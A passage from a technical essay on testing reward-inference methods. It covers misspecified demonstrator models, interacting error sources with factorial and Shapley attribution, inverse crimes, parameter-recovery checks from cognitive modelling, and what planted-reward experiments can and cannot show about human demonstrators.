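The Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over the available actions, so the method also has to assume which actions the demonstrator could take. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between vehicles with speeds of 0 and 1, with a planted weight of 1 on speed and β = 1. The demonstrator takes the faster one 73% of the time. Suppose also that the method wrongly assumes a third vehicle, with a speed of 2, was available. Someone who valued speed would usually have taken that vehicle, and the demonstrator never did, so the best fit is a weight of −0.41, which implies that the demonstrator dislikes speed. More data would reduce the uncertainty around this estimate without correcting it.

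The opposite mistake can be harmless. If all three vehicles are available but the method leaves out the fastest one, along with every record of the demonstrator choosing it, the remaining choices still split 73% to 27%. This is because the ratio of two Boltzmann probabilities doesn't depend on the other options. The method recovers the correct weight of 1, though it discards two-thirds of the data. So an experimenter who is unsure whether an option was available can test how the estimate changes without it.

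*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of missing options on a larger scale, although it describes the problem as one of imperfect demonstrators. Its 20 × 20 gridworld has 20 portals that move the agent to another square. In one condition, each demonstrator knows about only one portal and otherwise takes the best route without portals. With 20 such demonstrators, each knowing a different portal, 19 of them ignore any given portal. A method that pools their behaviour and assumes that everyone knew every portal will infer that hardly anyone wanted to use the portals.

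Kim and colleagues replace the probabilistic behaviour model with an upper bound ε, declared by the researcher for each demonstrator, on how much reward that demonstrator loses compared with the best possible behaviour. The method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its bound, so adding a demonstrator can only remove rewards from this set. Kim and colleagues prove that this can recover suitable rewards even if no single demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators together cover enough of the environment and the declared bounds are correct. They also construct cases in which a likelihood method's error stays above a fixed minimum while the error bound for their own method becomes arbitrarily small.

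They compared the two approaches on 20 random maps, with 100 trajectories per demonstrator. The score is how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short of the best possible score under the inferred reward, so lower is better:

| Demonstrators | Number | Declared bounds | Likelihood method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Each knows one portal | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |
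| Each knows one more portal than the last | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |

More demonstrators barely improved the likelihood method's score when each knew one portal, which is what a wrong behaviour model would produce. But the score uses the inferred reward as its standard instead of the planted one, so it is not regret. A constant reward would get a perfect score of 0. Kim and colleagues guard against such rewards by choosing, from the remaining candidates, the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy.

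A second experiment used a test that a constant reward could not pass. Five demonstrators solved arithmetic problems by calling tools, but each knew only one tool and made dummy calls to the others. The researchers trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the demonstrators' responses and measured how often it ranked a fully correct response above a nearly correct one, a test on which a constant reward would score 0.5. With declared bounds, the model scored 0.637 with one demonstrator and 0.752 with five, while the likelihood method averaged 0.323.

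Declared bounds are still assumptions about the decision rule, and they can be wrong. The two-action demonstrator with a planted reward of 2 takes the worse action 27% of the time and loses 0.54 per choice on average. If the researcher declares a bound of 0.3 on this loss, the method rules out every reward above 1.12, including the planted one. With the correct bound of 0.54, it allows every reward from −0.74 to 2, so even unlimited data cannot show which action is better. Kim and colleagues narrow the set by restricting the scale of the reward, and suggest tuning the bounds when they are unknown.

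The gap between the columns does not measure misspecification error alone, because the method with declared bounds, besides using a different behaviour model, combines the demonstrators differently and uses a baseline policy to select its answer. Giving the likelihood method a list of the portals each demonstrator knew, and changing nothing else, would show how much of its error came from wrongly assuming which options they had.

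## Interacting errors and shared assumptions

Most of these experiments change one factor and attribute the change in the result to it. The argument behind this practice has four steps:

1. Two runs differ in one ingredient and agree in all the others.
2. The difference between their results is therefore the effect of that ingredient, given the settings of the others.
3. The effect would be the same under any other settings.
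4. Each component therefore has a single effect, and the effects add up to the total error.

The second step is sound if the experimenter repeats the runs often enough to average out chance. The first is sometimes false, because some ingredients can't change alone. In the second algorithm of Shah and colleagues, the assumption that the demonstrator is nearly optimal enters only through the network's starting weights. Filan (2020) pointed out in an interview with Rohin Shah that the strength of this assumption therefore depends on training length and step size. Shah agreed that a penalty for moving away from the optimal planner would be easier to control. With this algorithm, an experimenter who gives the optimizer more steps also weakens the behaviour model's assumption of near-optimality.

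The third step fails more often.

### How the order changes the attribution

In the two-action example, with unlimited data and a perfect optimizer, the method returns these rewards:

| | No cap on the reward class | Cap at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct β | 2 | 1.8 |
| Wrong β | 1 | 1 |

The chain of estimates applied the cap first, which gave an approximation error of −0.2 and a misspecification error of −0.8. If the experimenter changes β first, the answer drops from 2 to 1 and the cap then has no effect. The misspecification error is then −1.0 and the approximation error is 0. Both orders are valid and give the same total.

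If the experimenter measures every change from the same starting point, the changes no longer add up to the total. Compared with the flawless method, the cap alone lowers the result by 0.2 and the wrong β alone lowers it by 1.0. These sum to 1.2, but the two flaws together lower the result by only 1.0. Compared with the flawed method, correcting β alone raises the result by 0.8 and removing the cap alone doesn't change it, for a sum of 0.8. The discrepancy of 0.2 is the interaction between the two flaws. It equals the result with both flaws, minus the two results with one flaw each, plus the result with none, or 1 − 1.8 − 1 + 2 = 0.2.

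Interactions can also make a flaw look like an improvement. Suppose the demonstrator's β is 2, the method assumes 1, the class has no cap and the data are unlimited. The pseudo-true reward is then 4. An optimizer that starts at 0 and stops at 2.1 ends up only 0.1 from the planted reward of 2, while a perfect optimizer ends up 2 away. With the correct β, the same number of small gradient steps would reach about 1.65:

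| | Optimizer stops early | Optimizer finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong β | 2.1 | 4 |
| Correct β | 1.65 | 2 |

Either repair alone makes the answer worse, but making both repairs makes it right. An experimenter who tried the repairs one at a time and kept only those that helped would leave both faults in place.

*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested all 32 combinations of five components in the scaffolding around a language-model agent. The study counted 183 violations of the common assumption that each component adds less when more of the others are already present. It concluded that adding whichever component helps most at each step is unreliable. The interference between components also reversed between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, so an interaction measured with one model may not hold for another.

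### The cost of a neural planner depends on the demonstrator

The appendix of Shah and colleagues contains enough results to test for an interaction between the planner and the behaviour model. The two methods below both assume an optimal demonstrator, and the scores are percentages of the maximum reward:

| Demonstrator | Exact planner | Neural planner | Cost of the neural planner |
|---|---|---|---|
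| Optimal | 98.1 | 87.3 | 10.8 |
| Boltzmann | 8.7 | 8.5 | 0.2 |

When the behaviour model is wrong, using an inexact planner barely lowers the score further. The Boltzmann demonstrator's behaviour was informative despite the low scores, because the same network scored 90.7% on it after training on a Boltzmann agent. Shah said in an interview with Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. This probably explains the planner's small effect, since an inexact planner can do little more harm once the wrong behaviour model has led the method to the wrong square.

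The score falls by 89.6 points from the best cell to the worst. The planner accounts for 12% of the fall if the experimenter changes it first, and 0.2% if the experimenter changes the demonstrator first.

Multiplying the effects instead of adding them doesn't fit every demonstrator either. It does fit the optimal demonstrator, where the network's score is 89% of the exact planner's, and 89% of 8.7 is 7.7, which is within the reported margin of 8.5 ± 1.0. But for the noisy version of the naive demonstrator, the network, an inexact planner, scored 52.8%, higher than the exact planner's 47.7%.

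The loss due to the planner also varied among the demonstrators without noise, from 4.7 points for the myopic one to between 9.2 and 10.9 for the other five. Shah told Filan that he thought the network's horizon was too short to express optimal planning exactly. A short horizon may matter less when the demonstrator is also myopic.

### Does the neural planner's cost outweigh the benefit of learning?

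According to the paper's abstract, the loss from using a neural planner dwarfs the benefit of learning the demonstrator's biases. However, the paper measures the two effects on different demonstrators. The benefit is an average over all twelve, but the loss is for the optimal demonstrator alone, which has no bias to learn and for which the exact planner's assumption is correct. Averaging the appendix's scores separately for demonstrators with and without noise gives a different picture:

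| Demonstrators | Exact planner | Network that assumes optimality | Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six without noise | 95.8 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Six with noise | 48.1 | 47.4 | 92.5 |
| All twelve | 71.9 | 67.0 | 89.5 |

The exact planner outperformed Algorithm 1, which learns the planner from known rewards, for every demonstrator without noise, even the biased ones it assumed were optimal. With noise, Algorithm 1 did better in five of the six cases, often by a wide margin. The abstract's conclusion therefore holds for the demonstrators without noise but reverses for most of the noisy ones.

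This comparison is unfair to exact planning, though, because the exact planner had the wrong behaviour model for the noisy demonstrators. It is not entirely clear what the planner assumed about noise. It used soft value iteration, which normally models a noisy demonstrator, so its failure with noisy demonstrators needs an explanation. Shah and colleagues don't give the temperature, which corresponds to 1/β. A wrong temperature alone should only rescale the inferred reward, and neither the reward class nor the score depends on scale. It could still matter if gradient descent stopped before reaching the right scale.

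Another possible cause is that soft value iteration, in its usual form, models a demonstrator that anticipates its own future randomness. The paper's noisy demonstrators instead plan as if they will make no mistakes, and act randomly only when choosing an action.

Two more experiments would help to identify the cause. In one, the planted demonstrator would follow soft value iteration itself. In the other, the method would use an exact planner that takes the ordinary maximum and then applies the Boltzmann rule. The second experiment would also provide the missing comparison between Algorithm 1 and exact planning with the correct noise. The paper's "Boltzmann" baseline doesn't provide it because it is a network trained on simulated Boltzmann behaviour. Shah told Filan that someone who assumed the Boltzmann model could skip the network and would do better, but the paper doesn't test this.

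### Testing every combination

A factorial design runs every combination of settings, so it measures interactions directly. *HyperSHAP* (2025) applies this design to ablation studies. It evaluates every subset of the changes between two configurations of a learning program, whereas the usual ablation study makes those changes one by one.

A full factorial design has 2⁴ = 16 settings if each of the four components of reward error has one flawed and one exact version, while the chain of estimates has five. With 50 datasets per setting, the full factorial takes 800 runs and the chain takes 250. A third version of each component would raise the full factorial to 81 settings. In large environments, some combinations are impossible because no exact substitute exists.

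The extra runs in a two-by-two design also make the estimate of each factor's average effect more precise. Suppose the results within each cell have variance σ² and the experimenter makes n runs per cell. A comparison of two cells has variance 2σ²/n, while the average effect of a factor has variance σ²/n because it uses all four cells. The interaction has variance 4σ²/n, so estimating it as precisely as a comparison of two cells takes twice as many runs per cell.

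A fractional factorial design saves runs by testing only some of the combinations, but it gives up estimates of some higher-order interactions (*Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, 2022). For example, the experimenter could run only the eight settings with an even number of flaws. The average effect of each component would then be mixed with the three-way interaction of the others. The two-way interactions would be mixed in pairs, so the experimenter couldn't separate the interaction of β and the optimizer from that of the reward class and the sample size. This is a poor choice if the experimenter suspects that β and the optimizer interact.

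### Averaging over orders

Researchers sometimes need a single number for each component's effect, but that number can depend on the order in which the components are changed. In *Concorde* (2025), a study of computer processor performance, reducing a processor's load queue before its cache made the cache appear responsible for almost all the slowdown. Reversing the order made the load queue appear responsible for nearly all of it. *Concorde* proposes using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, which averages each component's effect over all possible orders.

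For k components, let v(S) be the result when the components in the set S are flawed and the rest are exact. The Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other components. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With four components there are 24 orders, but they pass through the same 16 settings as the full factorial, so the average needs no further runs. With ten components there are 1,024 settings, and sampling some of the orders may be the only affordable option.

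*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which applies the method to bank forecasts, explains that the values always add up to the total because the effects along each order do, and averaging preserves the sum. In the two-action example, the Shapley values are −0.9 for misspecification and −0.1 for approximation. In the two-by-two table from Shah and colleagues, the values are 84.1 points for the change of demonstrator and 5.5 for the planner.

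However, an average can hide a change of sign. In the example where the demonstrator's β is 2, stopping early increases the distance from the planted reward by 0.35 when the assumed β is correct and reduces it by 1.9 when the assumed β is wrong. The optimizer's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.775. A reader who saw only that value would conclude that stopping early helps, so the experimenter should also publish the whole table. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) describes Shapley–Owen effects, an extension that reports the interactions separately.

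A related approach divides the variance of the result across settings among the factors. A factor's main effect is the variance it explains by itself, and its total effect also includes every interaction involving it. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) explains that the main effects sum to at most the overall variance, the total effects sum to at least the overall variance, and the Shapley effects sum to exactly the overall variance. In the same two-by-two table, with all four cells weighted equally, the planner's main effect is 7.6 and its total effect is 14.6, so interaction accounts for nearly half of its total effect.

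These measures are easiest to interpret when the factors vary independently. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) warns that Shapley effects can't distinguish a pure interaction from dependence between the inputs. An experimenter can usually set the factors independently, but not when one of them also changes another, as training length does in Shah and colleagues' second algorithm.

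### When the data come from the method's own model

A factorial design measures only the effects of ingredients the experimenter varies. If the demonstrator and the method share a flawed ingredient in every run, comparing the runs cannot measure the flaw's effect.

In the earlier example of an action that pays 0.2 at every step, a method with a ten-sweep planner returned 0.307 for a demonstrator that counts every payment. If the experimenter also simulates the demonstrator with the ten-sweep program, both make the same mistake and the method returns exactly 0.2. If the experimenter then gives the method an exact planner but keeps the ten-sweep demonstrator, the answer changes from 0.2 to 0.130, so the exact planner looks like the source of the error.

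Researchers who study inverse problems call this an inverse crime. They infer hidden causes from measured effects, such as the shape of an object from the waves it scatters. Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, defines the crime as using the same, or very nearly the same, theoretical ingredients to generate the data and to invert them. He credits the term to Colton and Kress, whose textbook requires synthetic data to come from a program with "no connection to the inverse solver". *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) says the crime should be avoided because it may artificially lower a method's error.

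Wirgin argues that the inverse crime isn't always a mistake, because a matched test can fail informatively. Suppose a measurement is a₁p + a₂p², where p is the unknown. Inverting it with the same formula gives two answers, the true p and −p − a₁/a₂, which shows that one measurement can't determine p. Similarly, the reflection of a wave at a single frequency fits infinitely many mirror positions, spaced half a wavelength apart. A second frequency eliminates the false ones. In reward inference, a matched test can likewise reveal the identifiability floor, and demonstrations from a second environment can eliminate false rewards.

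He also shows what happens when the models differ. If the data come from the quadratic formula and the method assumes a₁p alone, the relative error is |a₂p/a₁|. With a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, this is 5%, and it grows with the difference between the formulas. A test with an independent program therefore measures the effect of one particular mismatch, and a different program would give a different error. A matched test removes misspecification error by design, so it is suitable for studying the other components, but it would be a mistake to present its result as the error to expect from demonstrators in general.

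### Generating the data differently

*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on imaging electrical conductivity inside an object from measurements at its surface, recommends both kinds of test. The matched test comes first, without noise, to check that the program works. For the next stage, the best practice is to generate the data with an independent model of the physics. If the model uses a mesh of small cells, the data should at least come from a much finer mesh that isn't just a subdivision of the one used for inference.

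Generating data on a finer mesh than the one used for inference removes only one of the assumptions the two steps share. *A variational framework for Bayesian inversion in moving boundary Darcy flow* (2026), on fluids moving through porous material, generated data on 1,000 cells and inferred on 250 in its one-dimensional test, and used 5,458 and 3,386 in two dimensions. But the true material properties still came from the method's prior.

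*AdjointFlow* (2026) varied the size of the mismatch. Its network learned to infer an object's properties from wave measurements simulated with an eighth-order numerical scheme, and was tested on data from cruder fourth- and sixth-order schemes. A planted-reward experiment could similarly simulate the demonstrator with 10, 20 and 50 sweeps while the inference method always uses 10. It could also simulate a demonstrator who anticipates its own noise, then infer the reward with a model that assumes it doesn't. For continuous tasks, the demonstrator could plan on a finer grid than the method uses.

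Some researchers argue that a method avoids the inverse crime if it learns the model from examples. *Data driven regularization by projection* makes this argument about its own experiments because its method receives only pairs of causes and measurements, never the program that produced them. Algorithm 1 of Shah and colleagues similarly has to learn the decision rule from demonstrations with known rewards. But in both cases, the training and test data come from the same source, so the experiments don't show how the methods perform when the source changes.

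Another defence is that the ranking of methods can hold even if their absolute scores do not. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) concedes that its tests could count as an inverse crime, but says the ranking of its training losses should hold when the data-generating process changes. It tested this by varying the blur width in the simulated images, and the ranking held. Rankings are less stable in reward inference. With Shah and colleagues' demonstrators, adding noise was enough to reverse the order of the exact planner and Algorithm 1.

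### Recovery checks in cognitive modelling

Before cognitive scientists interpret a behaviour model fitted to people's choices, they routinely run the matched test, a planted experiment in which the fitted model also generates the behaviour. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) calls this parameter recovery. If the recovered values are biased or correlate weakly with the planted ones, either the program has a bug, which Wilson and Collins say is fairly likely, or the experiment yields too little information.

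In Wilson and Collins's example, a learner makes 1,000 choices between two slot machines that pay out 20% and 80% of the time. After each choice, the learner moves its estimate of that machine's value towards the outcome by a fraction α, the learning rate. It chooses by the Boltzmann rule with inverse temperature β. Wilson and Collins planted 1,000 random pairs of α and β, and recovered β best when its true value was between 1 and 10. Outside that range, they also recovered α less accurately, so a poor estimate of one parameter can be caused by the value of another.

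They recommend plotting the planted values against the recovered ones as well as computing a correlation. In the two-action example with unlimited data, a method that assumes twice the true β returns half of every planted reward, but the correlation is still 1. They also recommend checking whether the recovered parameters are correlated with each other when the planted ones were not. If the method had to estimate both β and the reward in that example, a high estimate of one would always come with a low estimate of the other.

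Wilson and Collins call even a successful recovery a "best-case scenario", because the process that produces real behaviour is probably more complex than any model.

Model recovery extends the check to the choice of behaviour model. The researcher simulates behaviour from each candidate model, fits all the candidates to every simulated dataset, and records which one is selected. The results form a confusion matrix, which shows how often each candidate is selected when each is the true model. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* did this for 12 models of how people revise their beliefs and recovered nearly all of them well, including the two selected on the real data.

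Such a table can show whether the data would reveal a wrong behaviour model, which parameter recovery alone can't do. If one candidate fixes β at 0.5 and another at 1, they predict the same choices in the two-action example with rewards of 2 and 1, so the procedure can do no better than chance at choosing between them. But the table covers only the listed candidates, so even if a researcher recovers all 12 perfectly, the demonstrator may follow a model that isn't on the list.

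### Which rewards and environments to plant

The results of a recovery check also depend on the parameters the researcher plants. The pandemic study used values estimated from its participants. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* simulated 200 participants per model with values from a broad range. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings* chose values that made the rival models hardest to tell apart, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.94 between their outputs, so that success would be more convincing. Wilson and Collins suggest matching the range of fitted values when the researcher has them. Otherwise, they suggest using values from earlier studies or, for a new model, as wide a range as possible.

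A Bayesian method has a further advantage when the planted rewards are drawn from its own prior. Suppose a method observes a reward with added noise of variance 1, and its prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior mean is half the observation. When the planted rewards come from that prior, the average squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for a method that reports the observation itself. If the planted reward is always 3, the Bayesian method's average squared error rises to 2.5, while the other method's stays at 1. The choice of planted rewards can therefore reverse the ranking of the two methods. Rewards drawn from the prior are right for checking that a posterior has been computed correctly, but a comparison between methods also needs rewards that are unlikely under the prior.

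The choice of environments determines which mistakes the score can detect. In the gridworlds of Shah and colleagues, a method could do well by finding the best square even if its rewards for the other squares were inaccurate. Positive and negative rewards were also roughly balanced, so acting on a random reward should score about zero on average, Shah told Filan. In a gridworld where most squares had positive rewards, acting on a random reward would score well above zero.

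The number of environments matters too. Chan and colleagues' test of whether the type of bias affected inference had more than 800,000 degrees of freedom but only 20 random environments. More trajectories from the same environments make the results for those environments more precise, but they don't show how much results vary elsewhere. An effect that appeared in all 20 could still be absent from up to 14% of such environments, at 95% confidence. Their gridworld and driving task, which have the structure that random environments lack, offer a partial check.

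## From synthetic to human demonstrators

Almost every demonstrator so far has been a program, but the usual purpose of reward inference is to learn what people want. To apply a planted-reward result to people, a researcher has to rely on an argument like this:

1. When synthetic demonstrators departed from the behaviour model in certain ways, the inference method made errors of a certain size.
2. People depart from the model in the same ways.
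3. Their departures are about as large.
4. Their departures vary from task to task as the simulated ones do.
5. The method will therefore make similar errors with people.

Simulations support only the first premise. The next three are claims about people, and watching people is not enough to establish them.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved how little we can infer about a person's preferences from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into policies. The planner includes all the person's biases, so it is what we have been calling the decision rule. They assume that the observer knows the person's complete policy π, so more data can't help.

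They prove that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner maps R to π. One such planner ignores the reward it receives and always returns π.

Someone who walks to the bakery every morning may like bread and plan well, hate bread and always choose the worst plan, or want nothing and walk out of habit.

It might seem that the observer could simply prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they show that this preference doesn't help. Three absurd explanations are always available:

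- The person has no preferences, and the planner returns π whatever the reward.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner maximizes immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner minimizes immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits the behaviour is enough to compute π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of these three. None of the three can therefore be much longer than the shortest explanation that fits. The observer can also take a sensible explanation, reverse the sign of the reward, and add a step to the planner that reverses it back. The result predicts the same behaviour and is almost as short, but under it the person wants the opposite.

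The length of a program depends on the programming language, so these results hold only for languages in which the extra steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias.

The theorem shows that behaviour alone can't confirm premises 2 and 3, not that simulation results fail for people. In the two-action example, the same choices fit a reward of 1 with β = 1 and a reward of 2 with β = 0.5, so even a complete record of them can't show whether a method that assumes β = 1 has made an error.

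Behaviour can still count against a particular explanation, because the theorem holds only if every planner is allowed. A Boltzmann demonstrator makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. If a person takes the better path 80% of the time at every fork, and the researcher believes the stakes are twice as high at some forks, then either the Boltzmann assumption or the assumption about the stakes is wrong, but the choices alone aren't enough to tell which.

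To choose between explanations, the researcher needs beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions, and argue that people must share such assumptions because people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes.

### Do people depart from the model in the same ways?

Chan and colleagues simulated each bias by modifying value iteration, and every resulting policy depended only on the current state. People's actions can also depend on what happened earlier. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied people who controlled robot arms remotely. They note that an operator's next action may depend on past actions, the history of the attempt and the control device.

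Pauses are a common example. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) note in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that a person may stay idle while deciding what to do, so idling is by far the most common action in that state. Suppose a person waits for three time steps and acts in the fourth. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 fits this behavior only if waiting is worth log 3, or about 1.10, more than acting. The method therefore has to infer a reward for doing nothing, although the person was only thinking.

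Mandlekar and colleagues found some evidence that history matters. They compared an imitation network that receives only the current observation with one that also has a memory. In a task where the robot moves a can between bins, memory raised the success rate by 4 percentage points on machine-generated data and by 14 points on data from six human operators. On data from a single experienced operator, the gain was only 5 points, but the network with memory succeeded every time, which left little room for a larger gain. The largest gains, of 54 points, came in a long task with two robot arms. That task had no machine-generated data for comparison, so its length may explain part of the gain.

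People may also change their behaviour because they know how others will use it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that annotators often adjust their answers when they believe the answers will shape a learning system. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's comparisons.) A simulated bias in planning doesn't include this reaction.

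Simulated demonstrators can also differ from people in how their errors are correlated. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) models each demonstrator as acting on the true reward plus an individual error, with an individual level of noise. In its gridworlds, the reward errors are independent draws from a distribution with mean zero, so they tend to cancel. For example, if the planted reward is 2, five demonstrators might act on rewards of 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, which average 2. If all five instead undervalue it by 0.5, the average is 1.5, and adding more people with the same error doesn't correct it.

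The method could fit the data by setting the shared reward to zero and attributing all behavior to personal errors, which is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Beliaev and Pedarsani prevent this by penalizing large personal errors, which amounts to a normative assumption that the demonstrators mostly want the same thing.

### Are the departures as large, and do they vary in the same way?

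In a simulation, the experimenter chooses how strong the bias is, and the average result depends on that choice. Beliaev and Pedarsani tested 121 combinations of noise and personal error. On average, policies from their method collected 30.3% more reward than policies from a standard method that treats all demonstrators alike. The advantage was greatest when personal errors were large and noise was low. The 30.3% average would apply to human demonstrators only if they were spread over the 121 combinations in the same way.

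Individual people also differ too much for one simulated demonstrator to represent them all. Mandlekar and colleagues divided their six operators into experienced, adequate and inexperienced pairs and trained the network without memory separately on 100 demonstrations from each pair. In a task where the robot places a square nut on a rod, the network succeeded 59%, 27% and 22% of the time respectively. We could learn little about the other pairs from a simulation calibrated to the experienced one.

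The fourth premise is about how departures change with the task. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a person's judgement. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A simulated buyer with one anchoring strength for all goods would not reproduce this difference.

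The same problem arises when a researcher measures β in a familiar task and uses it in an unfamiliar one. If the person's β is lower in the second task, the inferred reward will be too small, even though the researcher measured β correctly in the first.

### Ten people in Lunar Lander

Hong and colleagues tested whether their result about small model errors also held for human biases. Ten people played Lunar Lander with a few discrete actions instead of continuous ones, which made the craft more intuitive to control. Hong and colleagues thank members of their laboratory and institute for providing demonstrations, so some or all of the ten players came from there.

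The researchers used behaviour cloning to train one policy to imitate the ten people's combined trajectories. This policy served as the true human demonstrator. Like the players, it tended not to account properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. This happened mainly in the two layouts where the landing pad was off-centre, so this error depended on the task.

The behaviour model followed the human policy with probability α and a near-optimal policy otherwise. As α increased, the model diverged less from the demonstrator, and the error in the inferred position of the pad became smaller. The researchers also fixed the model at the near-optimal policy, moved the demonstrator from that policy towards the human one, and got similar results.

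The divergence was certain to fall, because mixing more of the true policy into a model can never increase its KL divergence from that policy. Suppose people take an action 70% of the time and the near-optimal policy takes it 99% of the time. The divergence is 0.78 at α = 0 and 0.07 at α = 0.5, a drop of more than 90%. The reward error also fell, which is an empirical finding.

However, a researcher trying to improve a model of people cannot follow this path, because it requires already having the true policy to mix in. A better theory of how people handle gravity might improve predictions in some states and worsen them in others. At α = 1, the model and the demonstrator are identical, so that end of the test is an inverse crime.

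Cloning also removes some of the ways people differ from simulated demonstrators. The cloned policy chooses actions from the craft's current position, speed and tilt, so it can't reproduce a person getting tired, improving with practice, or continuing a manoeuvre because they started it, unless the craft's state reflects this. A neural network tends to smooth out behaviour, giving similar actions in similar states. The researchers could generate as much data as they wanted from the clone, so the test avoided the problem of having only a few human demonstrations.

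A clone trained on pooled demonstrations loses the differences between people. Suppose five people always go left at two successive forks and five always go right, and the second fork looks the same whichever way they went at the first. The clone goes left half the time at each fork, so half of its trajectories combine a left and a right turn, which none of the ten people ever did. A method can't recover the two groups from the clone's data.

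The test therefore shows that the gradual relation between model error and reward error can hold for a bias that nobody designed, but not that it holds for each of the ten individuals. To check that, the researchers could run the inference method on each person's own trajectories, since they know where the pad was and can reasonably assume that the players were trying to land on it.

### Giving people a reward

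The closest experimenters can come to planting a reward in a person is to tell participants what to pursue and, ideally, pay them for it. The assumption above is a weak form of this method. Vernon Smith set out this approach for economics in *Experimental Economics: Induced Value Theory* (1976). If an experimenter promises to buy a worthless token from a participant for $5, the token is worth $5 to the participant. This works if people prefer more money to less when everything else is equal. Smith recognized that other things may not be equal, since participants may dislike the effort, enjoy the game for its own sake, or care what others earn.

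*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) used an assigned reward to study how people compare two short pieces of behaviour, called segments. Participants recruited online learned how a delivery van earned and lost money on a 10 × 10 grid. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. A coin added $1, and a roadblock cost $1. Reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. They practised driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

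They tested two behaviour models. The usual one, partial return, assumes that people compare the total reward collected within each segment. The alternative assumes that people compare regret, which here measures how far the segment falls short of optimal behaviour:

regret of a segment = V*(start) − (reward collected + V*(end))

V* is the most reward the van can still collect from a position. Both models use the Boltzmann formula but replace βθ, one with the difference in partial return and the other with the difference in regret.

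Suppose every move has a reward of −1 and the van is five moves from its destination, so V* is −5 if we leave out the reward for arriving. One segment takes the van two moves closer, and another takes it two moves further away. Both have a return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The first segment has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first.

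Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicted people's preferences better. Rewards inferred with it also led to policies that performed better under the assigned reward. The researchers could check this performance only because they had assigned the reward.

The example also shows what happens if people use regret and the method assumes partial return. To explain a preference of 98%, the method has to infer that the first segment pays 4 more than the second, although both pay the same. With unlimited comparisons, it would infer for each move

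r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s) + c

where c is a constant that the comparisons can't determine, because segments of equal length all gain the same amount from it. The terms in V* are potential shaping, which is harmless. But the constant can ruin the result. When the van drives in a loop, the terms in V* cancel, so in this example it earns c − 1 per move. If c is greater than 1, the van therefore earns more by driving around forever than by making its delivery.

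### What an assigned reward leaves uncertain

Knox and colleagues tested participants' understanding because people may misread the task. They also removed anyone who preferred hitting the sheep to avoiding it. The remaining participants were more likely to have adopted the assigned reward, but they were also less typical. In practice, reward inference can't filter out people who disagree with the true reward, because that reward is unknown.

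People may also have aims besides the assigned reward. Suppose one of two options pays 2 more than the other, but the participant enjoys the other option more, and that enjoyment is worth 1 to them. With β = 1, the participant picks the better-paid option 73% of the time. Someone who cares only about the money and has β = 0.5 would do the same. An experimenter who knows only the assigned reward could therefore mistake the extra aim for carelessness.

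The experimenter can separate these explanations by varying the payment. If the difference in pay rises to 4, the first participant picks the better-paid option 95% of the time and the second 88% of the time. Over 200 choices, that is about 191 and 176 better-paid choices, with standard deviations of 3 and 5, so the experimenter could usually tell the two participants apart. This assumes that β stays the same when the pay rises, but people may become more careful when more is at stake.

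The way the experimenter asks the question matters as well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues held the assigned reward fixed and tried to make people's preferences fit a chosen behaviour model more closely. They tested three changes:

- Showing people the partial return or the regret of each segment made their preferences conform closely to whichever model the researchers had chosen. This is possible only when the researchers know the reward.
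- Training people to use one of the models also produced close conformity. When people had to apply the training in a new domain, however, their preferences didn't conform to one of the two models at all, possibly because the procedure was too tiring.
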